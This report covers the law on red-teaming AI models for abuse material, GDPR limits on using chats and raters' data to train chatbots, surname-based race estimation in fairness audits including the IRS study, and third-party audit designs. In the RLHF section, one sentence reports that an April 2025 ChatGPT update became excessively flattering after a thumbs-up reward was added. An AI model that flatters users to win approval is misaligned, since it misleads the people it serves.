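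The EU has taken a less direct route. Its 2026 reform of the AI Act bans placing on the market any AI system that is intended to generate child sexual abuse material, or that could foreseeably generate it and lacks reasonable safeguards. According to recital 12, adequate safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. This is hard to demonstrate without testing.

An EU directive of 2011 requires member states to punish offences involving such material when someone commits them "without right", which leaves room for national law to recognise legitimate reasons as a defence. Recital 13 says the AI Act's ban should not prevent the use of a system where such a defence applies. One of its examples is legitimate red-teaming (deliberately testing a system for failures) to assess whether the system complies with the ban.

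This gives testers only limited help, because the recital refers to defences under national law without creating any. Recital 15 adds that the ban does not prevent prosecution under criminal law. A company testing its own product has good support in a country whose law recognises a defence. Elsewhere, it can cite the recital to a prosecutor as a sign of what EU lawmakers consider legitimate, but it could still face charges. An academic comparing many models may also fall outside the example, which mentions only testing for compliance with the ban.

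Britain's approach is the clearest for testers, because they can know before they start whether they have permission. It also lets ministers decide who can examine the models, so it would work best if they authorised some organisations that don't depend on AI companies for money or access.

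## Personal data as a training signal for alignment

The human feedback that developers use to train chatbots contains personal data about the users whose conversations become training examples and the raters whose judgements the model learns to satisfy.

### Where personal data enters

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

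1. OpenAI collected prompts, many of them from customers.
2. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
4. The first model learned to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

In step 3, the reward model gives each answer a score r, so that

P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

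Personal data enters at step 1 if a real person wrote the prompt, and at step 2 if the developer records who gave each rating. OpenAI filtered identifying details out of the training prompts. If a filter misses some of these details, the model may memorise them in the later steps.

| Training signal | Whose data it contains |
|---|---|
| Ratings by paid annotators | The annotator's, and the user's if the prompt is real |
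| Users' feedback, such as a thumbs-up | The user's, often with the whole conversation attached |
| Conversations reused as examples | The user's, and that of anyone the user mentions |

OpenAI has told users that it may train on an entire conversation if they rate an answer in it, even when they have opted out of training. In 2025 Anthropic began training on consumer chats unless users opted out, but excluded business customers' chats.

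Other people mentioned in a conversation can't opt out. If a user asks how to help a sister with bipolar disorder, the developer receives health data about the sister without her knowledge.

More feedback does not always make a model better. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and ChatGPT became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

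### Legitimate interest

Many users would ignore or refuse a request for consent, so developers in Europe usually rely on their "legitimate interests" under Article 6 of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out the test. The developer must pursue a legitimate interest, need the personal data for it, and show that people's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

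Making a chatbot safer is clearly a legitimate interest, but "improving our products" may be too vague. Britain's regulator said in 2024 that developers who scrape the web need a "specific and clear interest", according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The second part of the test is harder to meet, because invented conversations may work as well as real ones for some purposes. The third depends on what users could reasonably expect, how private the data are and how easily people can object. Objecting after training does little, because it is difficult to remove one person's influence from a finished model.

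European regulators disagreed about whether legitimate interest could cover training at all, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Board for a formal opinion (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The Irish regulator supervises many of the large American companies because their EU headquarters are in Ireland. In Opinion 28/2024, published that December, the Board accepted that legitimate interest can be a valid ground but left each case to be assessed separately. It also said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, later use of the model may be unlawful too. The opinion did not cover Article 9.

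Since then, training has mostly gone ahead. The Irish regulator made Meta halt its AI tool in 2024 over the tool's use of personal data, according to Euronews (2025). Meta began training on European adults' public posts in May 2025, after a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it. In a summary ruling, the court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis. The ruling is weak support for training on private chats, because people who post publicly, unlike those chatting privately, expect strangers to read what they write.

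LinkedIn told the Irish regulator in March 2025 that it planned to train on its European members' data. It then narrowed its plans, added safeguards for minors, and gave members a way to opt out, as LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025) reports. The regulator stressed that it had not approved the training.

In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), the EU Court of Justice also held that pseudonymised data, such as chats with the names removed, may not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from them. This could help a university that receives chats from a developer, though deleting names is often not enough, since someone who describes being the only vet on a small island is easy to find.

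### Sensitive data mixed into conversations

Legitimate interest does not lift the GDPR's separate ban on processing sensitive data, in Article 9. In *Meta Platforms*, the EU Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Any large collection of chats contains many sensitive items.

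A user can consent to training on their own health data but not on their sister's, and the author of a private chat has not "manifestly made public" its contents. In *Mind the gap*, written for a privacy professionals' association, the lawyer Alex Jameson concludes that no Article 9 exception fits model development neatly.

In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment about search engines, the Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so it need not check every page in advance. The Board thinks the same reasoning could partly exempt developers who collect sensitive data through web scraping. According to Jameson's summary of the conditions, the processing must resemble a search engine's, the collection must be unintentional, the developer must have found it genuinely difficult to tell beforehand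 whether it would capture sensitive data, and it must take measures to prevent the data from spreading.

These guidelines are still a draft, and the Board took comments on them until 30 October 2026. They also exclude data that a company already holds, such as its users' chats. A chatbot developer could make the same argument by analogy, but it would be weaker because the developer knows that users discuss their illnesses and can search the chats before training on them.

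The argument fails when the developer wants the sensitive conversations. The obvious examples for teaching a model how to answer someone who is suicidal are conversations with suicidal people, and a developer who selects them does so intentionally. Filtering out sensitive conversations also removes useful training examples. If 50,000 of a million conversations contain health data and a filter catches 90% of them, the remaining 5,000 may be lawful to use, but the model loses nine tenths of its examples about illness.

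### The pending reform of the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two AI-related changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would confirm legitimate interest as a legal ground for using personal data to develop and operate AI. A new exception, Article 9(2)(k), would cover sensitive data that remain in AI datasets or models despite a company's efforts to avoid them. These proposals are separate from the AI Act reform that became law in July 2026.

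The Council of the EU, which represents governments, changed its mind about the first proposal. In April 2026 it opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By June, what was left of several GDPR reforms had largely moved into recitals and guidance, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained. But the Council's position of 21 October brought the idea back as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the main points:

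- Companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, without asking for consent. The balancing test still applies.
- People have the right to object, and companies must have safeguards, whatever the legal ground.
- Sensitive data may be present only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.
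- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party that can't identify anyone. A contractor working on a company's behalf remains under the GDPR.

Under the last point, a labelling firm hired to rate a developer's chats is not exempt from the GDPR just because the developer has removed the names. The third point does not help a developer that deliberately selects conversations about suicide. The reform would therefore reduce the legal risk of ordinary training on chats, but not of the most sensitive safety training.

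None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. In October, Parliament's two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The social democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda".

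### The dispute over Article 88bis

The Austrian privacy group noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), noyb objects that companies could use decades of old chats and posts, including those of people who never used an AI product, and that the promised safeguards only repeat duties the GDPR already imposes. It also expects the text to mainly benefit the American companies that already hold the most data.

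noyb is right that the safeguards add little. But its claim that AI processing would become automatically lawful goes too far if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen reads the text. The real danger is that courts and companies treat the new article as a sign that lawmakers have already done the balancing. An explicit statement that they have not would answer much of this objection.

Some governments were also sceptical of the article. According to Ströbele Romero, Spain wanted companies to justify using real data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not have special rules for one technology. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions (ETUCE), opposed the article because of what it would allow companies to do with students' and teachers' data.

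*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters. Both accounts may be partly right, because Germany had pushed for more exemptions from the GDPR, and its reported complaints were about other matters, such as trade secrets.

EDRi wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package. Its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) argues that if the same data are personal for one company and not for another, everyone will have to keep reclassifying datasets as they pass between companies. This is a fair criticism of the rule on pseudonymised data, because a developer, its labelling contractor and an outside researcher could each hold the same chats under different rules.

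The main argument for reform is certainty. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) objected in September to recognising legitimate interest only in a recital, because companies could not rely on it and countries might interpret it differently. That worry is reasonable, since regulators diverged before 2024. Certainty would probably help smaller developers most, since Meta can afford to argue with a regulator for a year. The need for certainty is a less convincing reason to weaken people's rights, because a clear rule could equally require consent for private chats.

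### What Britain expects of developers

Britain's regulator, the ICO, has relied on supervision instead of new legislation. In 2025 it chose 11 developers of large models to examine, and in October 2026 it announced that ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, had made or promised changes. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

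The ICO expects developers that train on personal data to identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). These expectations resemble the EU's.

The ICO also admits that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with British law, and has raised this with the government. This implies that the regulator is tolerating training whose legal basis it considers doubtful. The companies' promises may improve privacy notices and opt-outs, but they can't add an exception for sensitive data to the statute.

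### Why it matters who the raters are

The legal debate is mostly about users' data, but a model also learns its raters' preferences. Suppose 80% of raters are in group A and 20% in group B, and that 70% of A but only 20% of B prefer answer 1 to answer 2. Overall, 60% prefer answer 1, so the reward model scores it higher. With equal numbers from each group, only 45% would prefer it, and answer 2 would score higher.

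Training can then exaggerate the majority's preference. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a weight β. If the model could give only these two answers and was equally likely to give either, the ideal result of training is

odds of answer 1 = e^((r₁ − r₂) ÷ β) = (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1 ÷ β)

At β = 0.1, a common setting in closely related methods, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer 1 about 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters preferred the other answer. Without data on who the raters are, the developer can see that the raters disagreed but not that most of group B preferred the answer the model rarely gives.

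Several studies have tested whether real groups differ in this way. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 American raters judge the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. Raters in the United States and India judged another 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (2024), by an overlapping team (Homan and colleagues), analysed 101,286 ratings of chatbot conversations. Race and sex together predicted judgements better than either did alone, with especially strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters reacted most strongly to how harmful a conversation was.

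Such evidence is weaker than the number of ratings suggests, because ratings by the same person are not independent. Dividing 123 people by five racial groups, two sexes and three age bands would leave about four people in each of the 30 groups, so one unusually strict rater could make a whole group look strict. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi et al., 2024), a later study of AI-generated images, had 630 raters in 30 groups, or 21 in each. It still found significant differences in how severe the groups judged harms to be. The raters as a whole also judged differently from experts trained on a safety policy.

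*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers quality as well as safety. It recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated answers in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven among those in Asia. Some of this variation is probably chance, since far fewer people took part in those regions than in Britain or the United States. Participants also chose what to talk about, so groups may have rated the models differently because they asked different questions.

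*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about training. In it, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave 25 ratings each. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings also behaved differently.

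But group averages are of little use for predicting any one person's judgments. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict how individuals would judge a text. Demographic details helped mainly by letting the models identify particular raters, and the models learned little about the groups. A developer may therefore need only a random code for each rater to preserve disagreement, but it needs demographic details to find out whether a group is missing or always outvoted.

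### Asking raters about themselves

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's contractors about their backgrounds in a voluntary, anonymous survey, and only 19 answered. Anonymity protected the respondents, but it also meant that nobody could compare ratings between groups, because that requires linking each person's background to their ratings.

As with job applicants, a developer needs an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR to record raters' ethnicity or religion. Volunteers in a study can usually consent freely, but contractors may fear losing work if they refuse. The developer should therefore make clear that refusing won't affect pay or assignments, and preferably have someone else hold the answers. If the aim is to correct bias, Article 4a of the AI Act may also apply.

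The ratings can themselves be sensitive. A rater who compares hundreds of answers about abortion and immigration reveals their political opinions, even if they never state them. Under the broad reading of Article 9 in the *OT* judgment, a developer could need an exception just to store those ratings with the rater's name.

Data minimisation requires a developer to have a reason for each question it asks. A developer that plans to compare three age groups doesn't need dates of birth, and it should pseudonymise what it records. Publishing the data needs more care. PRISM's 1,500 participants average 20 per country, so dividing them by sex and six age bands would leave an average of fewer than two people in each group. A colleague who knew that someone had taken part might then find their answers.

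In the United States, a developer may generally ask raters about their race, but recruiting paid raters by racial quota could be disparate treatment. Section 1981, a federal law dating from 1866, also bans racial discrimination in contracts, so calling the raters contractors doesn't avoid the risk. Recruiting widely and weighting the ratings afterwards is probably safer. In the example above, counting each rating from B 2.5 times and each from A 0.625 times gives the same 45% as equal numbers from each would. Weighting doesn't deny anyone work, but the result is less precise because it relies heavily on a few people.

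### Whether law is the main limit

For ratings by paid annotators, cost is probably a bigger obstacle than law. Having 123 people rate each of the 350 conversations took 43,050 ratings. With three raters per conversation, the same budget would have covered 14,350 conversations, and most developers would prefer the wider coverage. American companies can also record the attributes of raters in the United States with few legal restrictions, yet they rarely publish this data. Some companies now replace much of the human rating with a model that judges answers against written principles. This requires fewer raters but doesn't settle whose views the principles express.

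European law has delayed and narrowed training on ordinary conversations more than it has prevented it. It delayed Meta by about a year and forced LinkedIn to change its plans. Companies also exclude a lot of data through their own promises, since business customers would object to a supplier that trained on their documents, even if the GDPR allowed it.

The law matters most for sensitive conversations in Europe, where explicit consent is the only good exception for a developer that wants to train on them deliberately. How much this harms the models is unknown. Developers don't publish how many conversations they discard for legal reasons, and no public study has compared models trained with and without such conversations. An experiment using chats that people agreed to donate could test the effect.

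## Estimating group membership from names and addresses

American lenders that want to test for racial disparities without asking people their race usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed BISG to study racial disparities in medical care. The CFPB later used it to look for disparities in car loans, and the estimates supported a $98 million case against one large lender, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018).

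### How the estimate works

BISG starts with census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so that they add up to 1. P(area | race) is the share of the whole racial group that lives in that area.

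Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 60% to group B. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.03% of all members of A and 0.01% of all members of B:

A: 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00012

B: 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006

The probability that this person belongs to A is 0.00012 ÷ 0.00018, or 0.67, up from 0.4 on the surname alone.

The multiplication is valid only if surname and area are unrelated within each racial group, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) points out. This assumption doesn't quite hold. For example, Asian Americans named Patel and Nguyen tend to live in different places. A common extension adds first names and makes the same assumption about them.

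*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG mislabelled the race of 15.1% of Florida voters, whose self-reported race is on file. It often misclassified members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) found that BISG does much worse for people whose surnames are missing from the census list, and uses a language model's numerical representations of names to predict their race. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the census surname table with lists of names from each group, and performed as well as the standard method on voters in Florida and North Carolina.

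For a bias audit, calibrated probabilities matter more than correct labels. If the method gives each of 300 people a 0.67 probability of belonging to a group, about 200 of them should belong to it.

### What random errors do to an audit

Suppose two groups are the same size, and the estimated label is wrong for a share e of each, regardless of whether the person got a loan. Write a and b for the true approval rates. The people labelled A then have an approval rate of (1 − e)a + eb, and those labelled B have a rate of ea + (1 − e)b. Subtracting gives

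measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If e is 0.2, a true gap of 20 percentage points appears as a gap of 12 points. The auditor also needs almost three times as many people to detect the gap, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the measured gap.

The distortion is worse when one group is small. Take the lender that approves 60% of 800 applicants from A and 40% of 200 from B. If 20% of each group are mislabelled, half of the 320 people labelled B belong to A. The measured approval rates are 59% and 50%, a ratio of 0.85, so the lender passes the four-fifths test even though its true ratio is 0.67.

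An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it. Of the 560 people the lender approved, 160 have the label B. If x of the 560 really belong to B, then 0.8x + 0.2(560 − x) = 160, and x is 80, which is the true number. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) develops methods of this kind, which estimate how many approved applicants belong to a group without deciding which ones do. The simple correction above fails if the labels are wrong more often for approved applicants than for rejected ones.

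### Why real errors are not random

Errors in estimating group membership usually depend on the outcome being audited, because an address is a clue to income as well as race. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The rich one is 70% group A, and the poor one is 70% group B. An auditor who gives everyone the likeliest label puts the whole rich neighbourhood in A and the whole poor one in B. The researchers propose weighting instead, which counts each resident of the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B.

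The first two policies in this table come from their paper. All gaps are in percentage points in favour of A.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Likeliest label | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich area, nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich area, 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Approves 60% of A and 40% of B in both areas | 20 | 8 | 3 |

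Under the first policy, every member of B who gets a loan lives in the rich area, so the auditor counts them all as members of A. Weighting gives the right answer here because neighbours have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

Under the third policy, the lender treats neighbours differently by race, and both methods miss most of the gap. This policy looks most like plain racial discrimination, so a small estimated gap should not reassure an auditor.

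Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. When they estimated race from area alone, labelling overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Labelling only people whose group was at least 90% certain made the overstatement worse and left out 63% of applicants. A 50% cut-off came closer to the true gaps, but only because two errors offset each other.

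Weighting can also understate gaps. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a study of small-business loan applications that found a gap of 1.4 points when researchers weighted with BISG and 2.3 points when they estimated race from images.

Many audits use regression to compare applicants with similar finances. *STRATA* explains that when the group labels in these regressions are estimates, each group's measured result mixes the true results of several groups, which can hide a disparity even if most labels are right.

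### Reporting a range

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proposes that auditors report every disparity consistent with the data.

The lender that decides by district approves 455 of 650 applicants in the north, of whom 600 belong to A and 50 to B. In the south it approves 105 of 350, of whom 200 belong to A and 150 to B. An auditor who knows only these totals can't rule out that the lender approved nobody from B, or that it approved all 50 members of B in the north and gave all 105 approvals in the south to B. The gap in approval rates could therefore be anything from 70 points in A's favour to 27 points in B's. The true gap is 20 points in A's favour.

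Better estimates narrow the range but can still leave it wide. Suppose names and addresses sort the same applicants into a pool of 800 that is 95% A and a pool of 200 that is 80% B, which puts 92% of people in the right pool. If the lender approves 60% of A and 40% of B in each pool, the possible gap in approval rates still runs from 40 points in A's favour to 10 points in B's.

Such a range is honest, but a lender could use it to argue that nobody has shown anything. To narrow it further, the auditor has to make assumptions. BIRDiE, a 2025 method that *ℓBISG* describes, assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, a person's name has no bearing on the outcome. Suppose one neighbourhood has equal numbers of people with two surnames. A fifth of those with the first surname belong to group B, and the lender approves 56% of them. Four fifths of those with the second belong to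 B, and it approves 44%. If the names matter only as clues to race, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 56% and 0.2a + 0.8b = 44%

so a is 60% and b is 40%. Weighting would have found a gap of only 7 points. But BIRDiE's assumption fails if loan officers react to names, or if names also reflect social class.

### The study of American tax audits

The best-known use of these methods concerns IRS tax audits. The IRS has no data on taxpayers' race, because the tax form doesn't ask about it and the agency can't routinely use the Census Bureau's records.

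*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. It estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. The first-name data came from mortgage applications.

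The bounds of Kallus and colleagues were too wide to show even whether Black taxpayers faced more audits or fewer. The researchers therefore calculated the gap in two ways that tend to err in opposite directions. One was weighting. The other was a regression, which fits a straight line to audit rates as the estimated probability of being Black rises from 0 to 1. Write Y = 1 if the IRS audited the taxpayer, B = 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and p for the estimated probability. If the probabilities are calibrated, then in a large sample

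weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | p)] ÷ Var(B)

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, p | B)] ÷ Var(p)

The first covariance is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if people with a higher estimated probability face more audits than others of the same race. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

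To check this, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which records the race that voters report. They worked separately from the main analysis and passed on anonymised results. Both covariances were positive, and the estimated probabilities were close to the true shares. Because voters in one state may differ from taxpayers in general, the researchers also reweighted the sample to resemble the country and repeated the check in six other states, with similar results.

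"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

Most of the gap came from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to low- and middle-income workers. The gap was 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points among claimants and 0.1 to 0.2 among other taxpayers. The range for other taxpayers is less certain because the North Carolina data did not confirm the regression's assumption for that group.

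The IRS selects most EITC audits automatically, without using race. Even among claimants who underreported similar amounts of tax, Black claimants were audited more often. Because the IRS's model is confidential, the researchers simulated different ways of selecting returns. A model designed to find overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, partly because their returns seemed more likely to break the rules on claiming children. A model designed to find the most unpaid tax of any kind selected them less often, because the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. Auditing business income costs more per case, but it also found more unpaid tax in the simulation.

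The evidence that the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often is strong, though the exact ratio is uncertain. The researchers tested their main assumptions against recorded race, and a later study of residents in some tax-subsidised apartments found the same kind of disparity.

### What the tax authority did next

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers too often. Werfel promised that the IRS would use estimates of race only to study past audits, never to choose whom to audit. That September, the IRS (2023) wrote that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. The agency changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and announced two pilots of alternative selection methods.

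The IRS then started 53% fewer EITC audits in fiscal year 2024 than the year before, according to the Treasury tax inspector general's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). This helps many Black taxpayers but doesn't by itself make selection fairer. If audits fell by the same proportion for every group, the percentage-point gap in audit rates would halve, but Black claimants would still be about three or four times as likely as other claimants to be audited.

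The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and now makes its own estimates of race from names and addresses. But TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, and in May 2025 the IRS still considered it too early to report results by race. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

Missing data may have contributed to the disparity. The IRS told TIGTA that its records often lacked the Social Security numbers of Black and Hispanic fathers, which made it harder to confirm that they could claim their children. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found that the IRS counts an audit as successful if the taxpayer doesn't reply, and the agency's own research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it may keep selecting people who don't reply instead of people who owe tax.

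In January 2025 the Trump administration put the staff of the Treasury's Equity Hub on leave, and its order against diversity programmes probably stalled the IRS's effort to fix racial bias, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025).

### Rules on using estimates

American federal authorities have accepted estimated race as evidence in several areas. A settlement between the United States and Meta over housing advertisements names a privacy-enhanced version of BISG as the way to measure who sees the ads, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025).

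New York City prohibits estimating group membership in its annual audits of hiring tools. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city department that enforces the audit law, says that "imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit". Auditors must use the tool's real results and the demographic data that applicants supplied. If there is too little of this data for a statistically significant audit, they may use other employers' results or "test data", for which the city has set no standards.

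*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that, as a result, applicants who don't state their race drop out of the audit even if the hiring tool infers it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), auditors report that city officials suggested inferred labels might be acceptable as test data after all. If so, an employer might be able to estimate the race of invented or borrowed applicants but not of its own.

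The ban has a sensible purpose, because different estimation methods can give very different gaps and an employer could choose the most flattering one. But excluding people whose group is unknown also distorts the results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of the city's bias audits and found that the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule once missing demographic data is taken into account. It would be better to let auditors publish an estimate made by a prescribed method next to the figures from applicants' own answers. The city would also have to enforce the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

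British regulators have worried more about the harm proxies can do. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has examined LinkedIn's tools for targeting job advertisements. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, the notice for a talk by a member of its staff, explains that targeting by seemingly neutral details such as education or current employer can steer women towards care work and men towards better-paid technical jobs.

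The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, also criticised such estimates in a 2024 review of AI recruitment tools. It said that guesses about applicants' sex and ethnicity, sometimes based only on a name, were not accurate enough to monitor bias. This is a good objection to treating a guess as a person's actual sex or ethnicity, but a weaker objection to using calibrated probabilities whose errors an auditor has measured. Either kind of estimate may be special category data.

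### Whether guessing is an intrusion

Some people object to estimating someone's race or sex, even if the statistics are sound, because the person has not agreed to it, usually doesn't know about it and can't correct a mistake. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) presents the most detailed version of this argument, which concerns gender. It argues that a prediction is illegitimate to the extent that it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. A prediction can misgender them, and it treats gender as something a computer can read from a name or face.

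Dong and Wang nevertheless think such predictions can validly measure discrimination against women as a group. Someone who rejects applicants with women's names is reacting to the same clue that the estimates rely on. But the estimates can't measure discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, and the labels can add to that discrimination. Dong and Wang would allow estimation only if it is used to describe groups, helps fight discrimination in a way that other reasonable methods can't, and does as little harm as possible.

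They expect many of these arguments to extend to race. An estimate based on names and addresses will tend to miss a Black woman with an Irish surname who lives in a white suburb, though an employer who meets her may still discriminate against her. A study based only on such estimates is least informative about people whose names and addresses are not typical of their group.

One reply to the objection is that asking people doesn't always work. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the tax study, said response rates had plummeted at some agencies that made questions about race voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*. Without estimates, the disparity in tax audits would also have been much harder to prove, and the people it affected had not agreed to that either.

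A promise to use the estimates only for groups also protects people less if the organisation keeps each person's probability after the audit instead of deleting it. The same software can target advertisements by race, and *ℓBISG* can predict people's religious sect in Lebanon, where a leaked list of predictions could put them in danger.

Estimates of group membership also can't establish who should receive compensation. A borrower with a 67% probability of belonging to the group that a lender overcharged may not belong to it. American courts require a clear method for identifying the affected people before a class action can go ahead, so a lender could avoid paying many of the people it harmed even when there is good evidence of a disparity.

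The case for estimating group membership is strongest where the law forbids asking about it, as it does for an American car lender. The case is weak for a British employer, which could ask on its application form.

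## Trusted third parties and encrypted audits

A recruiter that is barred from recording its applicants' ethnicity could have an outside body record it and report back only totals. *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) proposes a trusted third party of this kind. The third party would hold the protected attributes and the recruiter would hold the names, so neither could link a name to an ethnicity without the other's help.

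### What each party would learn

In a simple version, the audit has five steps:

1. The recruiter gives each applicant a random code and a link to the third party's website.
2. Applicants who are willing enter the code there and state their ethnicity.
3. The recruiter sends the third party a list of codes with the model's decision on each, and later adds how well the people it hired did in the job.
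4. The third party matches the two lists and counts decisions and errors in each ethnic group.
5. It sends the totals to the recruiter and deletes the individual records.

Unlike anonymous headcounts, the codes link each person's group to the decision and the outcome, so the third party can calculate error rates.

| | Names | Ethnicity | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Yes | Totals only | Yes |
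| Third party | No | Yes, by code | Yes, by code |
| Anyone who obtains both files | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The separation is weaker than it looks in the table. If the recruiter invites four people and the report shows that all four belong to group A, the recruiter has learned each one's ethnicity. If the third party also receives ages, postcodes and career histories to compare applicants with similar qualifications, it may recognise some of them. The recruiter could also misreport its decisions, although the third party could catch this by asking some applicants what they were told.

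Some applicants will still refuse to answer, which can hide a disparity. A third party that already knows everyone's group avoids this problem.

### The audit of Dutch student grants

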